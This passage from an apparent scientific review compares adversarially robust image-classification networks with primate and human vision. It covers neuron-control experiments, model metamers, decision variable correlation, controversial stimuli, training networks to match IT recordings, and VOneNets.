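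Five sites per monkey, all in face patches, are still a narrow sample, and an advantage for face contours might not extend to neurons with other preferences. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes a broader experiment with five macaques, ten networks and recordings from V3, V4 and the front of IT. All the networks except AlexNet predicted responses to photographs about equally well. A robust ResNet and a robust vision transformer (a self-attention network) consistently controlled the neurons as intended, with correlations above 0.8 at some sites. The group's full study appeared in August 2026 and also found stronger control with robust networks, according to Reznik and colleagues.

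Robust and non-robust networks may not always predict neural responses equally well. In Ren and Bashivan's comparison, adversarial robustness was the only measure that predicted how well a network fits neural responses to naturalistic images. Such a difference could be too small to notice between two ResNet-50s but still show up across many networks.

### How a model can predict a neuron without controlling it

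*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* offers an explanation based on linear regression. A linear model predicts a neuron's response as w·x, where x is the list of an image's features and w is the list of fitted weights. Good prediction only requires w·x to be accurate for natural images. But to control the neuron, the experimenter changes the image along w itself, so errors in the weights matter much more. Natural images vary a lot in their coarse features and little in their fine ones, so the fitting data provide little information about the correct weights for fine features.

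For example, suppose a neuron responds to a coarse feature with a weight of 1 and does not respond to a fine feature. Across photographs, the coarse feature has a standard deviation of 10 and the fine one 0.1. The fitted model correctly gives the coarse feature a weight of 1 but wrongly gives the fine one a weight of 3. On photographs, this mistake adds an error with a standard deviation of only 0.3, and the predictions correlate with the neuron's responses at more than 0.999.

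Now the experimenter moves an image one unit along the fitted weights. The model predicts that the neuron's response will change by √10, or about 3.2. But most of the movement is in the fine feature. The coarse feature changes by only 0.32, so the neuron's response does too, a tenth of the prediction. This model can still predict the effect of images made with a better model, because those images mainly change the coarse feature, and this model's weight for that feature is correct.

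Adversarial training probably helps by making a network less sensitive to fine detail, which makes this kind of mistake less likely in the regression. A robust network could therefore control neurons better even if it doesn't recognise objects the way a monkey does. But the theory is simplified and linear, and it assumes neurons respond mainly to the kinds of variation found in natural images.

McNeal and Ratan Murty found a similar difference in models of the human brain. When they altered pictures to change a robust model's predicted response for a face-selective area, the pictures became visibly more or less face-like. For an area that responds to places, raising the predicted response turned people into parts of the background, and lowering it blurred or erased parts of the scene. With standard models, perturbations too small to show anything recognisable produced the same predicted change.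 The team has not yet measured people's brain responses to these images, so it is not known whether the brain areas would respond as the models predict.

### Different images that a network treats as the same

Networks and people can also differ in which changes to an image they ignore. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested this with model metamers, which are images that produce nearly the same activity as a given photograph at a chosen stage of a network but may look quite different from it. The name comes from perception research, where metamers are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look the same colour.

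To make a metamer, the team started with white noise and used gradient descent to change the pixels until the activity at the chosen stage matched the photograph's. Every later stage then matches too, including the class scores. If people are insensitive to the same differences between images as the network, they should recognise the metamer as the object in the photograph.

A metamer is the opposite of an adversarial image, because it can differ greatly from the original image yet produce almost the same response in the network. ResNet-50 reduces 150,528 pixel values to 2,048 penultimate units, so around any image there are at least 148,480 independent directions in which a very small change leaves all the units almost unchanged. Adversarial training limits how much a network responds to small changes, but it does not directly control which large changes leave its response nearly unchanged.

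In each experiment, about 20 people saw images briefly and chose among 16 categories. For ten standard networks, people recognised fewer metamers at each successive stage, and did little better than guessing at the last stages, where many metamers looked like noise. Feather and colleagues then tested five robust networks, and people recognised the metamers of each better than those of a standard network. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect. Even so, metamers from the late stages of robust networks remained harder to recognise than photographs, and having only 16 answers to choose from probably made them seem more recognisable than they were.

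More robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 standard and robust networks, robustness correlated with recognisability at 0.73, but mostly because the robust networks as a group had more recognisable metamers than the standard ones. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, but one's metamers were much more recognisable than the other's. This is good evidence that two systems can resist perturbations equally well without ignoring the same things.

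The metamers that people failed to recognise were often unrecognisable to other networks as well. Feather and colleagues infer that many of the differences between networks and people are quirks of individual networks, and that adversarial training removes some of them. The training therefore makes networks more like one another as well as more like people.

Passing the metamer test is weak evidence on its own. A network that copied its input would pass, because its only metamers would be near-copies of the photograph. We also learn little about IT specifically from the test, since the networks that best predicted IT recordings did not reliably have the most recognisable metamers.

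### Comparing decisions picture by picture

If a network and a monkey separate cats from dogs in the same way, the same cats should be easy or hard for both to classify. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) measures this agreement from the activity of monkey neurons and networks' penultimate-layer units. A decision variable measures how strongly an observer's activity favours one category over another. Decision variable correlation (DVC) is the correlation between two observers' decision variables across pictures of the same category.

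Suppose that two monkeys and a network view five pictures of dogs, and that a score above zero means "dog":

| Picture | Monkey A | Monkey B | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

All three observers classify every picture correctly, so comparing their accuracy would show no difference between them. But the two monkeys' scores correlate with each other at 0.6, while the network's scores correlate with theirs at 0.2 and 0.4.

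Qian and colleagues used Majaj and colleagues' recordings of neural responses to 3,200 pictures of objects in eight categories. They had 100 neurons from each of two monkeys, with V4 and IT combined. They first reduced each observer's activity to the 25 dimensions along which it varied most, because the networks have very different numbers of units. They found the line through this space that best separated the two categories in each of the 28 pairs. A picture's position along the line is its decision variable. They correlated these positions between observers, separately for the two categories in each pair, and averaged the results.

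Noise lowers any such correlation, so they also split each observer's neurons or units into two random halves and calculated

$$\rho_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r_{\text{between}}}{r_{\text{within}}},$$

where r_between is the average correlation between a half from one observer and a half from the other, and r_within is the average correlation between two halves of the same observer. If these are 0.2 and 0.5, for example, the corrected value is 0.4.

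| Comparison | Average DVC |
|---|---|
| The two monkeys, V4 and IT combined | 0.57 |
| The two monkeys, V4 only | 0.63 |
| The two monkeys, IT only | 0.41 |
| 43 standard networks with the monkeys | 0.29 |
| 9 robust networks with the monkeys | 0.27 |
| 13 networks trained on larger image collections, with the monkeys | 0.24 |
| Robust networks with one another | 0.69 |
| Raw pixels with each monkey | 0.15 and 0.20 |

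The difference between 0.29 and 0.27 is small compared with the variation among networks, so the safest reading is that adversarial training made no improvement. Among the standard networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy matched the monkeys less well, with a correlation of −0.70. The robust networks average about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with about 76% for the standard ones, so one might have expected them to match the monkeys better, but they did not benefit from this trend.

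The value of 0.69 shows that robust networks have a lot in common, but most of what they share differs from what the monkeys share. McNeal and Ratan Murty also found that robust models overlapped in the image changes they were most sensitive to. So if a perturbation carries over from one robust network to another, that is weak evidence that it will affect a brain.

A simpler way to compare observers is to count how often they make the same mistakes and correct for chance with Cohen's kappa. But two observers who differ in accuracy can't make all the same mistakes, so if d is the difference in accuracy, kappa can be at most (1 − d)²/(1 + d²). For observers who are 95% and 65% accurate, that limit is 0.45, however similar their decisions are otherwise. Qian and colleagues designed DVC to avoid this problem. When they calculated kappa from decisions read out of the same recordings and networks,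 it was 0.22 between monkeys and averaged 0.13 between networks and monkeys, so the gap does not depend on using DVC.

The size of the gap is less certain. The networks' scores are for V4 and IT combined, but the penultimate layer matches IT better than it matches V4. The two monkeys agreed less in IT than in V4, so a comparison with IT alone might show a smaller gap. The benchmark also comes from a single pair of monkeys. Data from a third monkey confirmed that more accurate networks matched less well, but one animal could not provide another estimate of agreement between monkeys.

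The pictures were also fairly simple. Raw pixels alone could separate pairs of categories with 70% accuracy, so some of the agreement between observers may come from basic features such as an object's outline. The monkeys only looked at the pictures, and the decisions came from a readout fitted to their neural activity. The animals might have used that activity differently if they had needed to choose.

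### Pictures that make robust networks disagree

Ordinary pictures are a weak test for classifiers that get most of them right. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, proposed using pictures that two models classify differently. Suppose that model A should answer "3" and model B should answer "7". The score of a candidate image x is

$$c(x)=\min\{p_A(3\mid x),\;p_B(7\mid x)\},$$

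which is high only if both models give their intended answer with confidence. A search then changes the image to raise this score. People judge the result, and whatever they answer, at least one of the models must be wrong about them.

People's judgements provide the correct answer, so researchers do not have to assume that a perturbation leaves it unchanged. Golan and colleagues tested nine models of handwritten digits. When they paired a model trained on ℓ2 perturbations with other models that had only learned to assign labels, the resulting images contained traces of recognisable digits, and people tended to agree with the robust model. But models that had also learned what digits look like usually predicted people's answers better, and no model fully explained those answers.

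Reznik and colleagues applied the idea to four recent robust ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. In the earlier experiments, pairs of robust models had often produced images in which people could recognise nothing. To get more recognisable pictures, the team searched over the inputs to BigGAN, a network trained to generate images like those in ImageNet, instead of over pixels. In each round, they tried 22 candidate inputs and moved towards those that brought the two classifiers closer to their assigned answers, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other.

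The result was 1,008 images covering eight categories and all six pairs of classifiers. Sixty people each judged 168 of them, giving ten judgements per image. They chose between the two categories assigned to the classifiers and rated their confidence. The team took whichever of the two categories had the larger logit as a classifier's answer.

| How well each of these predicts a person's choice | Agreement |
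|---|---|
| Each of the four classifiers, on images that targeted it | 48.6–51.3% |
| The majority of other people, on the same images | 85.0–86.8% |
| The same classifiers, on images that targeted the other three | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 further robust classifiers, average over all images | 67.3% |
| Another person, average over all images | 81.3% |

The two targeted classifiers always gave opposite answers, so each human choice matched exactly one of them. The four classifiers' scores therefore had to average 50%, or chance level, however people answered. The informative result is that no classifier did much better than the others. A simulation by Reznik and colleagues showed that if people's preferences had followed one of the classifiers, it would have scored about 86% on the images that targeted it. The test is strong evidence that none of the four is a good model of people on these images,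 but 50% is not an estimate of how closely robust networks in general agree with people.

Uncertainty among the participants does not explain the result either. When people said they were certain, the targeted classifiers still matched only 48.0% to 52.6% of their choices. On a score that also accounted for confidence, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L showed a weak positive relationship, but it was well below the agreement between people.

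The 17 additional classifiers are a better guide to robust networks in general, because the team did not use them to design or select any images. On average, they agreed with people 14 percentage points less than people agreed with one another. The more robust classifiers did not agree with people more often than the less robust ones.

Part of that gap probably comes from how the team chose the images. Two robust classifiers had to disagree on every image, but two people did not, and other robust classifiers are likely to share some of those two classifiers' weaknesses. The 17 classifiers agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with people. If researchers could instead select images on which two people disagreed, agreement between people would presumably fall too. The experiment also can't show whether adversarial training brought the networks closer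 to people, because all 21 classifiers were robust. Testing standard networks on the same images would be a simple way to find out.

### How robust networks can be both like and unlike primates

Much of the apparent conflict comes from testing different kinds of images. Adversarial training constrains a network only in a small region around each training photograph. Reznik and colleagues point out that outside those regions, the training objective does not directly constrain where the network places category boundaries.

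Two observers can respond alike near photographs and still disagree elsewhere. Suppose images have two features, x and y, and photographs all have y close to 0. A person sees a cat when their score, x, is above 0. A network classifies the image as a cat when its score, x − y²/10, is above 0. The two boundaries meet at y = 0, where both scores rise fastest in the direction of x. A small perturbation designed on the network therefore works equally well on the person. But at x = 0.5 and y = 3, the person's score is +0.5 and the network's is −0.4, so they disagree. A search for controversial images would tend to find cases like this one.

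This can't explain the low DVC of robust networks, because those pictures showed ordinary objects and nobody had optimised them to cause disagreement. The low DVC fits better with another finding by Prince and colleagues, whose standard and robust networks also predicted neurons about equally well on ordinary photographs. The robust network did better when they changed images along the networks' own gradients. Adversarial training may therefore improve a network's response to small, targeted changes without making its ranking of ordinary pictures more like a monkey's.

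The studies also differ in how much they adapt the network to the primate. In the steering experiments, researchers fitted new weights between a network's features and each recording site, which let them use the features that matched the neuron and ignore many of the others. Qian and colleagues fitted their readouts to category labels instead of to the monkeys' responses, and Reznik and colleagues used the classifiers' original logits. A robust network could have features much like those of IT neurons but combine them differently when it assigns a category.

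One could test this by fitting new weights on the penultimate units to people's choices for some of the controversial images, then predicting their choices for the rest. If agreement rose close to the 81.3% found between people, the mismatch would lie mainly in the final readout. If it stayed near 67%, the units would probably lack something people use.

Another source of difference is which system the images are designed to fool. Reznik and colleagues cite the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte's suggestion that each biological visual system may have its own weaknesses, which remain hidden because nobody can search for them directly. Feather and colleagues consider whether people might similarly have quirks in what they ignore, but doubt that such quirks are unavoidable, since changes to training and design greatly reduced them in networks. That reduction doesn't establish how many quirks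 people have.

Finally, these experiments define "robust" differently. Guo and colleagues, like Gaziv and colleagues, based their models of IT on a ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 2. Reznik and colleagues tested classifiers trained to resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255, and they leave open whether their results extend to other kinds of robustness. At least four of their 17 additional classifiers also appear in Qian and colleagues' set, so the two studies that found a mismatch are not fully independent. Some of the contrast between good control of neurons and poor agreement on categories may therefore come from testing different networks.

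## Whether copying the primate brain makes networks robust

Comparing existing networks with primates can show whether brain-likeness and robustness occur together, but not whether one causes the other. A more direct test is to make a network more like primate cortex and then attack it. Dapello (2022), in *Towards an Artificial Visual System More Like the Primate Visual System*, argues that networks more faithful to biology are better models of the brain and also recognise objects more robustly. Guo and colleagues concluded from their recordings that this belief "might not be well founded". The main experiments supporting this belief come from Dapello and collaborators, who copied IT in one project and V1 in another.

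### Training a network to resemble IT

Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, recorded from electrodes across IT in six macaques. They then adjusted all the layers of a network so that its late stage became more like IT, while preserving its accuracy at recognising objects. Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell (2026), in *Monkey upload*, describe the network as a CORnet-S that had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs. In outline, such training reduces a sum of two losses,

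$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{IT}},$$

where L_class is the usual classification loss, L_IT falls as the late stage becomes more similar to IT, and λ sets how much the recordings count. The similarity measure was CKA, which Guo and colleagues also used when they looked for the layer closest to IT. Let X be a table of network responses with one row per image and one column per unit, and let Y be the same for IT sites. After subtracting each column's average,

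$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F},$$

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result runs from 0 to 1.

CKA does not pair units with neurons. Suppose two IT sites respond to four pictures with (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), relative to their averages, and two network units respond to the same pictures with (0.7, 0.7), (−0.7, 0.7), (−0.7, −0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). The units' pattern is the sites' pattern rotated by 45 degrees and slightly shrunk, so CKA is exactly 1, although neither unit's responses match either site's. This training therefore copies how a population of neurons arranges images relative to one another.

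Dapello, Kar and colleagues trained networks under a range of conditions and measured how closely each resembled IT in animals left out of the training, using two quite different sets of images. Networks that were more like IT also matched human behaviour more closely and were more robust to white-box attacks, and the correlation was strong.

The attacks were very small. The published figure uses an ℓ∞ budget of 1/1020, a quarter of one step out of 255. On a 224 × 224 colour image, the perturbation's ℓ2 length is then at most 0.38, about an eighth of the common budget for training robust networks. If the clean pixel values are whole steps, saving the attacked picture as an ordinary image file would round the perturbation away. Such small attacks are useful for ranking standard networks, because larger attacks reduce their accuracy to almost zero, but they are a poor test of a robust network.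 In the earlier V1 project, attacks of this size hardly affected three adversarially trained ResNet-50s. Alignment with IT therefore makes a fragile network less fragile against attacks of a size that ordinary adversarial training already handles.

The gains carried over to images with different statistics, but not to kinds of object missing from the IT training set. A general mechanism for resisting perturbations should have protected unfamiliar objects too, so training on the recordings probably changed the network's responses mainly to the objects the monkeys had seen, which came from only ten categories according to Jain and colleagues. Adversarial training also depends on the photographs used, but engineers can apply it to all of ImageNet, and nobody has recorded IT responses on that scale. Dapello, Kar and colleagues call for larger neural data sets.

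Other groups report similar results. *Bridging Artificial and Primate Vision* (Djambazovska, 2023) reports that aligning a network's late features with IT recordings made it more robust to adversarial attacks and other image changes. The network's similarity to IT again generalized to new animals. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) cite gains from aligning networks with human neural data and ask what mechanism produces them.

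### Whether the recordings themselves matter

Almost any extra loss can change how a network learns, so a gain in robustness might have little to do with the brain. Researchers commonly check for this by training control networks on shuffled or random targets, as Dapello, Kar and colleagues did. Shuffling keeps the responses but assigns them to the wrong pictures.

Jain and colleagues show that this check is harder to interpret than it seems. They trained a small network, CORnet-Z, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, while also training three of its stages to resemble recordings from macaque V1, V4 and IT. They compared three alignment losses on 19 kinds of image corruption, such as fog and pixelation, and trained each network from ten different random starts. They did not test adversarial attacks.

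With a loss called DCCA, aligning all three stages with the real recordings made the network no more robust than one trained without any. Shuffling the recordings sharply reduced robustness to every corruption, which means the shuffled targets did harm. A loss called VICReg gave better evidence that the real recordings help. It made the network more robust than the one trained without recordings to four corruptions (contrast, saturation, fog and frost), and for at least three of those the shuffled version did significantly worse. With the third loss, InfoNCE, shuffling made no difference.

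Even the successful version gave no reliable gain on 15 of the 19 corruptions, and its networks classified only about 45% of clean pictures correctly. Jain and colleagues point out that their network was much shallower than the earlier one, had not learned from ImageNet first and used different losses. Their results are a reason to ask for comparisons with both shuffled targets and no targets before attributing any gain in robustness to the brain data.

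The evidence that the recordings are replaceable is more direct for V1. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which random data with similar statistics worked about as well as V1 recordings. *A Brain-Inspired Regularizer for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) started from a method that trains a network to match the similarities between images found by a model of brain recordings. The model's similarities correlated highly with similarities computed from the pixels alone. A version with no neural data still made networks more robust to a wide range of black-box attacks, in which the attacker can query the network but not see its gradients.

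### A model of V1 at the front of a network

In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020), Dapello, Marques and colleagues instead built a simulation of primary visual cortex (V1) into the networks. They had noticed that, across 30 networks, accuracy under weak white-box attacks correlated at 0.85 with how well a network predicted the responses of 102 neurons in macaque V1. The correlation was still 0.73 without the three adversarially trained networks.

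Their VOneNet replaces the first block of a network with a fixed model of V1, which training cannot change:

1. A bank of filters responds to edges of particular angles, sizes and degrees of fineness. The filters' settings follow the distributions that physiologists have measured in V1.
2. Half of the channels imitate simple cells, which respond to an edge at an exact position. The other half imitate complex cells, which tolerate small shifts.
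3. Random noise is added to each response, with a variance equal to the response itself, as is roughly true of spike counts.

The rest of the network then trains on ImageNet as usual. The attacks used PGD with ℓ∞ budgets of 1/1020 and 1/255, ℓ2 budgets of 0.15 and 0.6, and two budgets in a third norm.

| Network (all ResNet-50) | White-box attacks | Common corruptions | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
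| Standard | 16.4% | 38.8% | 75.6% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 | 52.3% | 32.3% | 62.4% |
| Training on noise and restyled pictures | 17.3% | 52.6% | 74.1% |
| With the V1 model | 51.1% | 40.0% | 71.7% |

The VOneNet, which includes a model of V1, was almost as accurate under attack as the adversarially trained network, and it lost far less accuracy on clean images. But it started from a higher accuracy, and the attacks lowered it by 21 percentage points, compared with 10 for the adversarially trained network. The adversarially trained network had also been trained on changes 4 to 16 times as large as the ℓ∞ attacks in this test. The largest ℓ2 budget, 0.6, is smaller than any that Guo and colleagues used on IT. With stronger attacks, the VOneNet's accuracy eventually fell to zero.

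#### Which parts of the model helped

Dapello, Marques and colleagues then removed or changed one component at a time. Removing the noise lowered accuracy under attack by 30.6 points to about 20%, only slightly above the standard network's. Removing complex cells lowered it by 4.5 points. Drawing the filters' settings evenly from the biological range, instead of from the measured distributions, had no detectable effect on accuracy under attack.

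Adding the same noise to an ordinary ResNet-50, however, produced less than half of the improvement on a combined score for attacks and corruptions. Something about the V1 filters makes the noise more useful. The filters' exact statistics seem to matter little for attacks but may matter for corruptions. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) repeated the change of filters on another set of images and found a relative loss of 8.72% in robustness to corruptions.

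These results weaken the correlation between V1 prediction and robustness that had prompted the project. VOneNets with and without noise predicted V1 about equally well, but the version with noise was far more robust. V1 prediction scores usually rest on averaged neural responses, so they can miss the noise that protected the network.

#### Whether the attacks were strong enough

Noise is a well-known source of false robustness, because it can hide the gradient from the attacker without removing the weakness. To counter this, Dapello, Marques and colleagues averaged ten noisy gradients at every step of the attack. Whether ten is enough depends on how noisy they are. If the noise in one gradient is ten times as long as the true gradient and unrelated to it, a single sample has a cosine of about 0.10 with the true gradient. Averaging ten samples raises this to 0.30, and averaging 100 to 0.71.

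NeurIPS (2020) published reports from four reviewers, one of whom raised this point. That reviewer also objected to the small steps and the reliance on a single kind of attack, and noted that dozens of earlier defences had failed under better attacks. After the team added further checks, the reviewer supported publication but remained somewhat sceptical.

Later work has raised the same doubt without settling it. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) tried to test seven VOneNets with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, one of which needs no gradients. They had to exclude the VOneNets because the attacks would not run on them, which they attribute to altered or hidden gradients. They suggest that earlier studies may have overestimated these networks' robustness. That is possible, but since the attacks did not run, this test did not show that the networks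 are vulnerable.

In one of the original experiments, Dapello, Marques and colleagues trained a VOneNet with noise, then switched the noise off for both the attack and the classification. More than half of the gain in robustness remained. Without noise, the gradient is exact, so noisy gradients cannot explain that part of the gain. Training with noise seems to have made the later layers more stable. Running AutoAttack on this noiseless version would be a good next test, since noise could no longer interfere with the attack.

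### Whether brain-like networks tend to be robust

Hoak and colleagues also ran the broadest survey of this question, attacking 118 networks that had scores on 106 Brain-Score benchmarks. They used ℓ∞ budgets of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255. Average likeness to neural recordings explained at most 13% of the variance in accuracy under attack. Average likeness to human behaviour explained 7.1% at the smallest budget and was not a significant predictor at the other two. Performance on engineering tests, such as recognising objects at low contrast, explained up to 27%.

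Individual benchmarks varied widely in how they correlated with robustness. Some of the strongest positive correlations came from predicting V1 and V2 responses to pictures of textures, and from tests of whether a network classifies objects by shape rather than texture. Many of the behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness at the two larger budgets. The V1 recordings appear to be the same ones that Dapello, Marques and colleagues used, so the two studies' agreement about V1 is not fully independent. With 106 benchmarks and three budgets, some high correlations would arise by chance.

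The best benchmarks do not necessarily show how to make a network robust. In the VOneNet comparison, a network trained with noise and with restyled pictures meant to make networks rely on shape scored 17.3% under attack, barely above the standard network's 16.4%. For V1, there is good evidence that making a network more robust makes it more like the brain. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports that adversarially trained networks, which were given no neural data, predict V1 neurons better than ordinary networks do and prefer a range of fine and coarse detail more similar to that of V1.

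Even this link does not appear at the level of decisions. Qian and colleagues found that robust networks matched monkeys' decision variables no better than standard networks did. Among the robust classifiers that Reznik and colleagues tested, the more robust ones did not agree more with people.

### Copying experience instead of neurons

Tong and Jang (2026), in *Ecological Vision Hypothesis*, propose that human vision may be robust because people spend their lives recognising things that are blurred, dim or partly hidden, whereas networks learn mostly from clear photographs. In support of this idea, Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, trained networks on a mixture of clear and blurred pictures. These networks predicted neural responses to objects better than standard networks did, relied more on shape and coped better with several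 kinds of visual noise. Parde, Zhao and Tong (2026), in *Better Models Through Worse Images*, extend this work to other kinds of degraded pictures.

This plausibly explains why people can read a sign in fog, but its relevance to adversarial images is less clear. In the VOneNet comparison, the network with the best score on corruptions had almost no protection against attacks, and the adversarially trained network did worse than the standard one on corruptions. Training on blurred pictures might still help a little by discouraging a network from relying on fine detail, but blur and bad weather aren't chosen to be the worst possible change to an image, as attacks are meant to be.

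### How far copying IT could go

Guo and colleagues' recordings imply a limit to how much robustness a network could gain by matching the sensitivity of IT sites. If its penultimate units became exactly as sensitive as those sites, a standard ResNet-50 would improve about tenfold, but a robust one, whose units were already slightly less sensitive than the sites, would gain nothing. Because the sensitivity measured in IT is a lower bound, a faithful copy could be more fragile than the robust network it replaced.

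The success of Dapello, Kar and colleagues does not contradict this, because they improved a standard network, which was well below the ceiling, and tested it at a tiny budget. The informative experiment would be to align an adversarially trained network with IT and attack it at a budget of 3 or more. If it became more robust than the same network trained further on shuffled recordings, the recordings would have to be improving robustness in some way other than making units less sensitive.

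#### Population structure

That something could be the arrangement of images across the population, which CKA measures. But CKA is insensitive to low-variance dimensions, which attacks can exploit. Suppose that IT responses vary along one dimension with a standard deviation of 10, and that a network copies this dimension perfectly but adds a second, unrelated one with a standard deviation of 1. CKA between IT and the network is then 0.99995. If small perturbations can push the network far along the second dimension, and its readout gives that dimension a large weight, the network is fragile despite its nearly perfect score. One remedy would be to add images perturbed to change IT activity, along with the recorded responses, to the alignment data.

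Another candidate is how quickly the variance of neural responses falls off across dimensions. In mouse V1, the variance along the nth largest dimension is roughly proportional to 1/n, so the hundredth dimension has about a hundredth of the variance of the first. According to one theory, a slower decline would give so much weight to fine detail that tiny changes in an image could cause large changes in the response. *On 1/n neural representation and robustness* (Nassar, 2020) imposed this structure on networks and found that it made them more robust to attacks. Adversarially trained networks also come closer to the decline seen in macaque V1. This is some of the better evidence for copying structure rather than units, but it comes from V1, and there is no equivalent experiment for IT.

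VOneNets show that a network can gain robustness even when small perturbations still change its units' responses. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* measured the cloud of responses to many slightly perturbed versions of one photograph across the layers of several networks. Adversarial training kept the cloud about the same size from layer to layer. In VOneNets it grew, as it did in a standard network, but noise made the clouds for clean and perturbed pictures overlap. Guo and colleagues' measure is designed to remove noise, so it would miss a defence of this kind in IT. A network trained on averaged recordings would fail to copy the defence because averaging also removes noise.

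#### Decoding

The stages after IT are the least explored. Decisions can be robust even when the units behind them are sensitive, so a network with IT-like units might do better if it also combined their outputs as the brain does. Kumari and colleagues' results hint at this, because they got a gain from training a robust network's later layers to resist perturbations too. But the networks in the alignment experiments learned their final readout from category labels. Fitting the readout to primates' choices on ordinary pictures may not be enough, because many of Hoak and colleagues' behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness. The choices would have to include some about pictures close to a category boundary, and ideally come from animals whose IT responses were recorded on the same trials.

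Even a perfect copy of the whole pathway would be no more robust than primates. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo needed only about twice the perturbation budget to disrupt people that they needed for a robust network, so a complete copy of human vision would be at most about twice as robust as such a network against attacks of that kind.
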